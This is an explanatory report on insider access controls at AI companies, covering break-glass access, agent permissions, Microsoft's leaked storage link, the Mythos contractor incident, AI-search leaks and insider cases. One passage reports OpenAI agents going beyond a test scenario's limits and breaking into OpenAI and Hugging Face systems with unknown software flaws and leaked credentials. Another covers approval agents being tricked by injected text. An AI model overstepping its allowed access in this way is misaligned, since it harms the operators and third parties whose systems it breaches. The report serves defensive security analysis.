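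OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes firmer statements. According to the framework, OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, a second proof of identity, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It regularly reviews who may use the interfaces to those weights and limits the rate of use. It also screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. The framework's "risk tiers" rank how dangerous a model's abilities are and are unrelated to staff permissions.

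The framework is most specific about weights. It also lists training data and customer data as critical assets, but it doesn't specify which staff may read raw traces or chains of thought, or for how long, so readers can't tell whether someone in Ruth's position at OpenAI would need any approval.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges" and removed shared services that attackers might exploit. It doesn't say how many people lost access or how much access remained.

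The same post has the clearest evidence that tighter security slows research. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its defences, and in August a significant number of research jobs were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Most of this delay probably came from isolating programs from each other and from the internet. Waiting for a colleague to approve access is a much smaller burden, and the post doesn't measure it separately.

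OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A company that tightens security without this priority could halt the research meant to determine whether its models are dangerous. Some employees had worried instead that managers cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

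### Emergency access that becomes routine

The 2026 job description also says break-glass access should be "exceptional". OpenAI's 2024 post allowed exceptions for research if other controls made up for them, but it doesn't use the term "break-glass".

Companies need an emergency route because the access system itself can fail. If AccessManager stopped working, the engineers who could repair it might be locked out. Google keeps special keys for such lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and records everything an engineer types while using them. Google Cloud lets a person act on a production machine without anybody's approval only in this case. Barrett and colleagues would restrict emergency access to the team responsible for keeping services running, and for some systems would allow it only from particular guarded rooms. They also want teams to test it regularly.

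Hospitals show how an exception to access rules can become routine. Many patient record systems let staff open a file without the usual permission if they declare a need. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of one hospital system and found that staff used this option too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

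A hospital has good reason to allow emergency access generously, because a patient could die if a file is locked. An AI company can be stricter when the problem is a wrong answer on returns. But staff face similar pressure to use the emergency route whenever the normal one is slow and the emergency one takes one click. Once half the staff use it, an investigator can't pick out the suspicious cases.

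Google's teams review their own uses of emergency access, for example at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues think close teammates are good at this because they can tell when someone keeps opening a resource that the job doesn't require. If the same legitimate task keeps coming up, the team builds a normal tool for it. At Ruth's company, a string of emergency requests for chains of thought would suggest that the two-hour grants took too long to get.

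### Permissions for AI agents

Staff increasingly hand work to AI agents, which need access of their own. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find out why the model still answers "14 days". If the agent uses her credentials, it can do everything she can, including editing the hidden instructions on the live service, and the audit log will record its actions under her name.

The 2026 job description rules out shared credentials. OpenAI wants people to delegate permissions to agents for particular actions and a set time, with every action attributed to whoever performed it. Ruth's agent would have its own identity and could read this shop's traces but not change anything, and its permission would end with the job. Google Cloud already offers part of this by letting customers' agents take on a role only when an automated task needs it, instead of holding it permanently.

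For agents, the limit on actions probably matters more than the limit on time. Four hours restricts how much a person can read, one trace after another, but an agent can get through far more of the log store in that time, and Ruth could start 20 agents at once. The person-hours in the earlier calculation would hardly change, but the company would be much more exposed.

Agents may also do things that nobody asked for. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that a model with authorised access poses the same risks as a human insider, because an insider can do harm with or without meaning to. It calls for the US government to test, monitor and restrict such models much as it does cleared staff, but acknowledges that misbehaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily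 mean that models will act the same way in ordinary use.

By the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents had gone beyond the intended limits of a test scenario and broken into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, then into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Brockman, they combined previously unknown software flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. An agent that exploits a flaw doesn't request access, so a system like AccessManager has no request to refuse. Access rules help more with leaked credentials, provided the credentials give narrow access and expire quickly.

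Agents could also approve some requests, since Anthropic's experiment suggests that software may detect a dangerous request more reliably than a tired person does. But multi-party approval only works if the parties don't all fail together. Barrett and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same kind of office computer, an intruder who can take over the requester's computer can probably take over the approver's too. To address this, Google makes requesters confirm its riskiest operations on a separate, specially secured phone.

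Two agents that run on the same model could have a similar problem, because text that tricks the first into asking for too much might also trick the second into agreeing. A company could use a different model for approvals, or have a person decide the most sensitive ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

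## Microsoft's exposed storage link and the contractor route to Claude Mythos

When a grant in a system like OpenAI's AccessManager expires, the engineer loses the role, but a key or link they created while holding it may keep working for years. Microsoft researchers published such a link in 2020, and nobody outside the company reported it for almost three years.

### A download link that opened too much

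Microsoft AI researchers used a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to share image-recognition models through a link to Microsoft's cloud storage. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the security firm that found the problem, explains that the link gave access to the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private files. These included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

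The link also let anyone delete or overwrite the files. The models were in a format that can carry hidden code that runs when someone loads them. An attacker could have replaced them with altered copies and infected everyone who trusted Microsoft's page, though Wiz doesn't report that anyone did.

Wiz gives this timeline:

- 20 July 2020: the link first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021.
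- 6 October 2021: the day after it expires, someone extends it to 6 October 2051.
- 22 June 2023: Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft.
- 24 June 2023: Microsoft disables the link.
- 7 July 2023: a replacement appears on GitHub.
- 18 September 2023: the incident becomes public.

The link's first expiry date took effect in October 2021, which presumably stopped the downloads, and somebody then set a new expiry date thirty years away. People who choose an expiry date by hand for a link that strangers rely on have good reason to choose a distant one.

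Microsoft (2023) described the harm more narrowly. It said that the exposed information belonged to two former employees and that the link put no customer data or other internal services at risk. Microsoft didn't say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. That may have been hard to find out, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, records such use in detail only if an administrator has turned on logging for the account.

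Microsoft regularly scans its public code for leaked credentials. Its scanner had also flagged this link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

### How a signed link works

Microsoft calls such a link a shared access signature, or SAS token. It is an ordinary web address with some extra fields at the end. Trend Micro, another security company, published an example from the installer for Microsoft's PC Manager program. Its main fields are:

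- `se=2024-03-16T09:17:53Z`, the expiry date and time
- `sr=c`, the kind of resource it opens, here a "container", which is roughly a top-level folder
- `sp=rwdl`, the permissions: read, write, delete and list
- `sig=` and 44 characters, the signature

People needed this link only to download an installer, but it too allowed writing and deleting.

The signature makes the other fields trustworthy. Every storage account has a secret account key, and the signature comes from a calculation of this form:

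signature = HMAC(account key, resource + permissions + expiry + other fields)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a secret key and a text into a short code, which serves here as the link's signature. If a user changes the expiry year in the link from 2021 to 2051, the old signature no longer matches, and the user can't produce the right one without the key.

When a request arrives, the storage service repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the codes match and the expiry date hasn't passed, it grants access to the files without checking who sent the request.

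This is fast because the service doesn't have to look anything up, but it means administrators can't list the links that have been created. A developer's browser fetches the account key and calculates the signature on the developer's own computer. Azure doesn't record this or store the finished link, and the account still looks private in the settings.

Links are hard to revoke for the same reason. There is no stored link to delete, so an administrator has to change the account key, which invalidates the link's signature. This also disables every other link signed with that key, and the administrator can't easily warn the people who depend on them.

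A malicious engineer with two hours of approved access to the account key could sign a link that lasts thirty years. The link would keep working after the approval system ended the engineer's role on schedule. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers who break into storage accounts already create such links to get back in later. To prevent this, Wiz suggests blocking the operation that gives out account keys, then changing the keys once to disable existing links.

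### Tokens issued by a service

A company can avoid most of these problems by letting only a central service sign tokens. Suppose Ruth's company has one, and she needs to read the chain of thought behind the shop's wrong answer:

1. Her debugging tool sends the token service proof of her identity, such as a recent sign-in with a physical security key.
2. The service checks that she has a current grant for that conversation.
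3. It signs a token that names her, allows her to read one trace, and expires in an hour. It also records that it issued the token.
4. The trace store checks the signature and expiry time, then shows her the trace.
5. If she needs longer than an hour, her tool requests a new token, and the service checks her grant again.

The trace store still doesn't have to look anything up, but administrators now have a list of every token and can cut Ruth off by ending her grant. Her last token then stops working within the hour, and nobody else loses access.

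Azure already offered some of these safeguards in 2023. One type of SAS token was tied to its creator's identity and lasted at most seven days. Another could depend on a policy stored on the server, which an administrator could withdraw. The researchers used a third type, which had neither of these safeguards and no maximum lifetime. Microsoft recommends that all SAS tokens last an hour or less and that programs request new ones as needed.

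### One hour compared with thirty years

If a thief is equally likely to steal a token at any point in its lifetime, then on average the thief will have half that lifetime left to use it.

| Token lifetime | Average time left for the thief | Tokens needed for a year of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8,760 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | about 52 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 |
| 30 years | 15 years | 1 |

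The thirty-year token gives a thief about 263,000 times as long as the one-hour token. A thief may have longer to use a token on a public page, because it can be found from the first day. Microsoft's link had more than 28 years left when Wiz found it.

The shorter time matters most for large thefts. Copying 38 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half days. In half an hour, a thief could copy about 225 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the total. But a thief who has already found 30,000 chat messages could probably copy them in about a second.

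Expiry also doesn't recover files the thief has already copied, and those files may contain other credentials. The workstation backups in Microsoft's account held passwords and keys, which could have stayed valid after the link stopped working.

Ruth's tool can get a new token every hour because her laptop holds proof of her identity, and a thief who copies that proof may be able to get new tokens too. Companies can make the copy less useful by tying the proof to a particular device or requiring a new sign-in. Anthropic does some of this for its model weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, staff use hardware security keys, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. These measures help less if the intruder controls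 Ruth's laptop while she is signed in.

Short-lived tokens also cause problems for training runs, which can take weeks and have to read data and save checkpoints throughout. With a one-hour token and no way to renew it, a run would fail after an hour. Engineers can give the job a longer token or let it renew the short one. Renewal is usually safer because the company can withdraw it, but if the token service goes down for more than an hour, every running job could lose access to its data.

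Microsoft's researchers needed access to last even longer, since a public download has no natural end date. Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, so that a badly configured link exposes only material the company meant to share.

AI companies still leak credentials often. In November 2025, Wiz reported that 65% of the companies it examined from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. A single forgotten test key is enough to count a company in that group, so the figure is a poor measure of the damage. But it suggests that companies can't rely on noticing every leak, and an expired key does little harm even if its leak goes unnoticed.

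### How outsiders reached Mythos

Short-lived tokens offer less protection when the person requesting them is authorized. This was part of the problem in April 2026, when outsiders used an unreleased Anthropic model with a contractor's help.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Next Web reported that the company withheld the model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access so that they could strengthen their own security first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

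According to a longer extract from the story in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them, along with related software. The group then found Mythos by guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup that works with several developers, had revealed details of that format. The members used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

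Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report probably describes the same events but gives a different method of access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a software flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. rud.is adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform. The contractors then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos, which they had access to for about two weeks.

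Both accounts involve a vendor's systems, contractors, and roughly two weeks of access in April. They may describe the same group, if a contractor with legitimate access to the platform found the flaw, took the key and then guessed where Mythos was. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is makes that connection, so there could have been two separate groups.

In either case, the people involved could send Mythos questions and read its answers. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use many other unreleased models. In April, Anthropic said that the suspected access took place in a vendor's environment and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The August report concluded that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation.

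A rival with access to a model's answers can still use them to train another model, which is called distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the copying model. A program with a valid key could probably collect that many transcripts in two weeks. There is no report that this group tried to do so.

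Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from CAL-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. The Risk Report says Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. But Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, before its own monitoring had caught the problem.

### The missing check

If access came through the contractor's legitimate account, a token service would have kept renewing the tokens because the contractor was entitled to them. If the contractors took an API key through a flaw, short-lived keys would have forced them to exploit the flaw again each time one expired. That would have inconvenienced them and perhaps given Anthropic a chance to notice, but it wouldn't have kept them out.

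The more important missing control was least privilege for each model, meaning that a contractor hired to evaluate one model gets a credential that works only for that model. Here, a credential from one job also gave access to Mythos, and the main remaining obstacle was knowing where to find the model.

A model's location is hard to keep secret because everyone who uses the model needs it and it appears in code and configuration files. In this case, it also followed a pattern that another company had leaked. If each credential had worked only for specific models, the group could have guessed the location correctly and still received only an error message.

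An audit log could have provided a second check. The group built simple websites, which might not have triggered a monitor that looks for dangerous requests. A program that compared the models each contractor used with the models they were assigned would have been harder to evade, because even one harmless request to Mythos would have been a mismatch.

Logging on the same platforms had another gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the record of what those filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access during this period, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

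Anthropic still had conversation transcripts, which partly made up for the missing record. It used a model to search them and flag those that were high risk. Of the 1,197 flagged, most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic couldn't have done this review if it had deleted the transcripts to prevent leaks.

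### Contractors as insiders

Developers often know much less about contractors than about their own employees. Outside vendors vetted the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

More people had access through the companies invited to use Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have accessed the model, but the only reason he gave was that an online forum had done so easily.

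Anthropic protects its weights much more strictly than the use of its models. Two people have to approve access to the weights, and the company limits outgoing data, though rud.is notes that these protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders. The extra protection makes sense because a company can shut off a stolen API key but can't recall stolen weights. But the people with the least vetting should still have only narrow permissions, especially when there are tens of thousands of them.

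A developer could give each contractor an individual account with access to only their assigned models, and close it when the assignment ends. This takes some work, because contractors change projects often and may need several models for a comparison. If the vendor forgets to update a permission, a contractor can't do their job. Software could reduce these mistakes by setting permissions from the list of assignments.

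Contractors also don't need to see an API key. The platform can keep the key and attach it to each request after checking the contractor's account. Anthropic similarly asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to keep API keys outside the environment where the model runs (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The key still needs narrow permissions, because a flaw in the platform could expose it, as apparently happened in April.

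The same post describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Those changes mainly protect Anthropic's core systems, which the contractors apparently never reached. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing separate security practices for partners that use Mythos 5, a later model that also runs without cyber safeguards.

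## Shared code and internal AI search at OpenAI and ByteDance

A company can limit a contractor to one model because it hired the contractor for one job. Companies can't as easily predict what a permanent engineer will need to read, so many software companies let engineers read nearly all of their code. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code had been able to see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job.

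OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository. It also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees worried that a determined thief could still find crucial information there. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Employees had raised security concerns with senior managers and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

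OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the weights, or other critical details of its models, and that its internal tools are now regularly reviewed. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could largely be true, because the employees were describing several years and OpenAI was describing the present. But the employees and OpenAI seem to disagree about how sensitive the monorepo is. It could be sensitive even without model weights, since code can reveal training methods. Reuters didn't name its sources and OpenAI has an interest in sounding secure, so outsiders can't tell how much a curious employee could learn from the monorepo today.

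### Why a monorepo is hard to divide

Engineers like monorepos because they make it easier to find and fix faults in other teams' code. Suppose the shop's current returns policy gives the 30 days in a table, and another team's code for turning web pages into text for the model drops tables. In a monorepo, Ruth can open that code, find the fault and propose a correction the same afternoon. If each team had its own repository, she might not know the code existed. AI coding agents benefit too, because they can follow a fault from one project into the next.

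GitHub grants read access to a whole repository at a time. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a company can limit a program to selected repositories, make its access read-only and give it a token that expires after an hour. None of these settings hides one folder from someone who may read the rest of the repository. GitHub can also require a folder's owners to approve any change to it, but this doesn't restrict who can read the folder.

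Some other code-storage systems can hide individual folders. On GitHub, a company has to move sensitive code to another repository or accept that everyone with access to the monorepo can read it. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code with different security needs may not belong in the same monorepo. OpenAI's reply to Reuters suggests that the company uses separate repositories for at least some of its work.

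Broad read access also makes every employee's account more valuable to an intruder. In July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over the account of an OpenAI employee whose coding agent was connected to the company's code. Through that account, they reached the monorepo less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped without reading any source code, so they didn't learn how sensitive the contents are. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers reported the problem.

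In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another "security sprint", in which researchers from Cathedral Systems will work with its teams and models. It also plans to increase its rewards for reports of critical flaws more than fourfold. OpenAI said in the announcement that 25% of its "product engineers" had joined the previous sprint, which was probably the August reassignment. It had not announced a start date for the new sprint.

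The earlier sprint focused on finding and fixing weaknesses. It may not have changed who can read what, because companies grant broad read access to a monorepo deliberately, and a search for software flaws wouldn't necessarily identify it.

### How AI search joins scattered pieces

The monorepo was dense and complicated, which Reuters suggested may have deterred some attackers in the past. AI agents make such protection much weaker. A person who skims 1,000 lines an hour would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to get through a hypothetical monorepo with 50 million lines of code. The same code is roughly 500 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. 100 agents each reading 5,000 tokens a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

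A good search tool doesn't even have to read everything, because it can go straight to the relevant passages and combine them. A secret training recipe might be spread across four places:

- a file with the settings of a training run, listed under a code name
- a chat message that explains why the team abandoned its earlier settings
- a slide with test scores from before and after the change
- a comment in the code that connects the code name to a model

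None of these gives away much alone. Suppose a curious employee has a 10% chance of coming across each piece, and that the chances are independent. The probability of finding all four is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

With an assistant that finds each piece 90% of the time, it is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

Each piece is now nine times as easy to find, which makes the complete recipe more than 6,000 times as easy to find. The ninefold figure is probably too low, since one piece often contains a name that leads to the next. Even so, an assistant helps most with secrets that a company has scattered widely.

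This is a problem for companies that protect information by labelling documents, because each file gets a sensitivity label but nobody labels what the files reveal together. An assistant could give its answer the highest label among its sources, but in this example all four might be ordinary internal documents that any engineer may read, in which case any engineer could read the answer too.

The same search helps honest staff. Without it, Ruth might never find the chat message from eight months ago in which somebody explained why the model misreads returns policies.

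### Checking permissions at every search

An internal assistant should show people only what they could already open themselves. OpenAI's data agent follows this rule for tables. For an assistant that searches code, documents and chats, the check could work like this when Ruth asks why the model ignores shop policies:

1. The assistant takes her identity from her sign-in and never from the text of her question. Otherwise anybody could type that they were the head of research.
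2. It searches an index, which holds copies of passages from the company's files. Each passage carries a list of the groups that may read the original.
3. The search software discards every passage that Ruth's groups may not read. It does this before the language model receives anything.
4. For the remaining passages, the software asks the original code store or document system whether Ruth may open them now. The list in the index could be a day old, and she may have left a project this morning.
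5. The language model writes an answer from the passages that are left and links to them.
6. If the assistant needs another search to complete the answer, the software repeats the checks.

The last step matters because an assistant may run dozens of searches for one question. A single check when Ruth signs in would miss any permission she lost afterward, and it couldn't cover files the assistant discovers only while searching.

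Leaks become likely when the assistant searches with broader rights than the person asking. The indexing program has to read everything, and the quickest way to launch an assistant is to let it answer through the same account. The assistant would then find the secret training recipe, which Ruth may not read, and include the explanation in its answer to her question. Ruth wouldn't have broken any rule or known that the source was secret. The document system's log would show only that the assistant had opened the file.

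Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, as an AI search assistant does when it reads restricted files to answer an employee who can't open them. Instructing the model not to discuss restricted material is a weak defence, because the model already has the text and a cleverly worded question may draw it out. A refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss the recipe for the next model, the employee learns that the recipe exists.

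An assistant that checks permissions on every search can still leak information when it shares the results. If Ruth asks her question in a group chat, the assistant may check only her permissions and then show the answer to 60 people, some of whom have fewer permissions than she does. It might also save her answer and reuse it when a colleague with fewer permissions asks the same thing. To prevent these leaks, the assistant has to check the permissions of everyone who will see an answer, which makes it slower and its answers in large groups less useful.

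The checks also enforce whatever permissions already exist, so if every engineer may read the whole monorepo, an assistant that works perfectly will search all of it for any of them. Avakian advises companies to start by finding out what an agent's credential gives it access to, including through connected services such as chat.

### An arrest, and questions to an internal assistant

On 9 October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found an audio recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device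 to intercept conversations. The case has not gone to trial.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had previously queried an AI tool that OpenAI provides for its staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the BBC, dates the queries from 17 August to 16 September. They concerned building addresses, calendars, meeting room capacity, and where the company's leaders and outside partners met. One was "can you list today's meeting in this room". Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that only executives and their assistants could book the room where staff found the recorder. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan also used the tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

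The two sides disagree about what this shows. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If OpenAI dated the recorder correctly, the September recordings from before that date must have been made with another device. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

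Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Jury selection should begin on 20 January 2027.

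No public evidence shows that broad access to code or documents led to the hidden recorder. Even very strict file permissions wouldn't stop someone from hiding a recorder in an office and capturing what people said aloud. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

A permission check could have blocked, at most, some of the alleged questions. A new employee might reasonably ask for a building's address or a room that seats six, and a properly built assistant would answer. The check could have blocked the question about the day's meetings if the room's calendar was private, and the search for documents about executives' travel if the engineer had no right to open them. The public accounts don't make clear what permissions he had or how the tool answered most of the questions.

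A company could also look for suspicious combinations of harmless questions, much as RAND's researchers propose flagging people who request material from many compartments. But this could also flag an employee who organises visits for business partners and routinely asks about rooms, calendars and executives. The tool's records did preserve the questions in plain language, which can reveal more about a person's purpose than a list of opened files. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune, Gioino's publication, asked whether the questions had alerted it before staff found the recorder.

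### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI already limited access to some projects through a system called "tenting", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Only people whom the company has "read in" to a project may see information about it. OpenAI used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024, and separated code, data and even conversations between teams.

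This strict form of compartmentalization sets limits that a permission check can enforce. If the training recipe is inside a tent, the four scattered pieces should be inside it too, and an assistant that checks permissions won't combine them for anyone outside. The tent fails if one piece remains accessible outside it, for example because somebody discussed the old settings in a general chat channel before the company set up the tent.

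Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular things they needed. The first tents apparently grouped too much together, perhaps because drawing one boundary around a project is quicker than deciding who needs each part of it. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper's sources quantified the delay.

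Some of the harm from these restrictions is hard to notice. Suppose the cause of Ruth's wrong answer lies in a tented project. Her assistant finds nothing, so she may conclude that nobody has studied the problem and spend two days on an experiment that another team finished in March. The assistant could instead show her that a restricted project is relevant and give her a contact. That would save her two days, but anyone looking for secret projects could use the same feature to find them. A company might reasonably allow such hints for most tents and forbid them for a few.

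Restricting access can also harm a company's culture. Reuters reported that the comparatively open research practices at OpenAI and Anthropic help them recruit and encourage creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If that is right, managers will be tempted to use tents only for obviously valuable projects and leave the rest of the code open.

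### ByteDance's block on outside tools

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is blocking outside AI tools from all its "L4" code repositories and from L4 documents in Feishu, its workplace software, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a leaked notice. The rule took effect in November 2026. L4 is one of ByteDance's own sensitivity levels and is unrelated to RAND's ISL4, although both rule out outside coding assistants.

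The rule mainly affects employees who bought their own accounts for tools such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. When an engineer asks one of these tools to fix a bug, it usually sends the relevant code to the vendor's servers. If the account is personal, ByteDance has no contract with the vendor for that use and probably can't see what the engineer sent. The engineer also keeps the account and its saved conversations after leaving the company. These vendors also compete with ByteDance in AI.

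Staff discussed the notice, including how ByteDance's own AI products relate to outside ones. Hong Dingkun, the executive responsible, replied on the company's internal network that a leak of anything at L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Hong denied that ByteDance wanted to push people towards its own tools, and argued that banning alternatives is a poor way to promote a product. The reported block covers only L4, so outside tools can apparently still access L3 material, even though Hong's reason applies to it too. ByteDance may have judged that a wider ban would disrupt too much everyday work.

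The two companies' measures leave different gaps:

| | OpenAI's tenting | ByteDance's block |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Which employees can see a project | Which AI tools can read L4 material |
| Employee outside the project | Sees nothing | Sees as much as before |
| Malicious employee inside the project | Can still copy that project | Can still copy the files by other means |
| Outside AI vendor | May still receive code from people inside the tent, unless another rule forbids it | Receives no L4 material through the blocked tools |
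| Internal AI assistant | Finds tented material only for members, if it checks permissions | Unaffected |
| Main cost | Teams can't learn from each other's work | Engineers lose some tools for L4 work |

ByteDance's rule probably does less harm to collaboration, because colleagues can still read and discuss the same code. It burdens individual engineers, who have to use an approved tool or do more of the work by hand. Nobody has published figures on how much time they lose, which depends on how good the approved tools are. If those tools are much worse than Claude, some engineers may photograph the code on their screens and upload the pictures to Claude on their phones. ByteDance would find that harder to detect than the connections it has blocked.

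## Linwei Ding at Google and what access logs can catch

A company that lets its staff read widely can still record what they open and where they send it. Google kept such records while Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors used computer logs as evidence against him at trial. But the logs didn't stop the copying, and Google searched the relevant entries only after a tip about his other job.

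### Nineteen months

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres. He copied material from internal documents into new files on his work laptop, then uploaded those files to his own cloud storage. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) and an account of the trial in The Wire China give this sequence:

- 21 May 2022: Ding uploads the first 129 files.
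- 2 May 2023: he makes the last upload to this account.
- 24 November 2023: he presents his own start-up to investors in Beijing, without having told Google that it exists.
- 2 December 2023: while in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google notices.
- 8 December 2023: he tells a Google investigator that he isn't looking for another job, and signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies. The investigator closes the case.
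- 26 December 2023: he resigns.
- 29 December 2023: Google learns of the Beijing presentation, cuts off his access, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads.
- 6 January 2024: the FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Google therefore took 19 months to discover the first upload and almost eight months to discover the last. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

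In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October Ding was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

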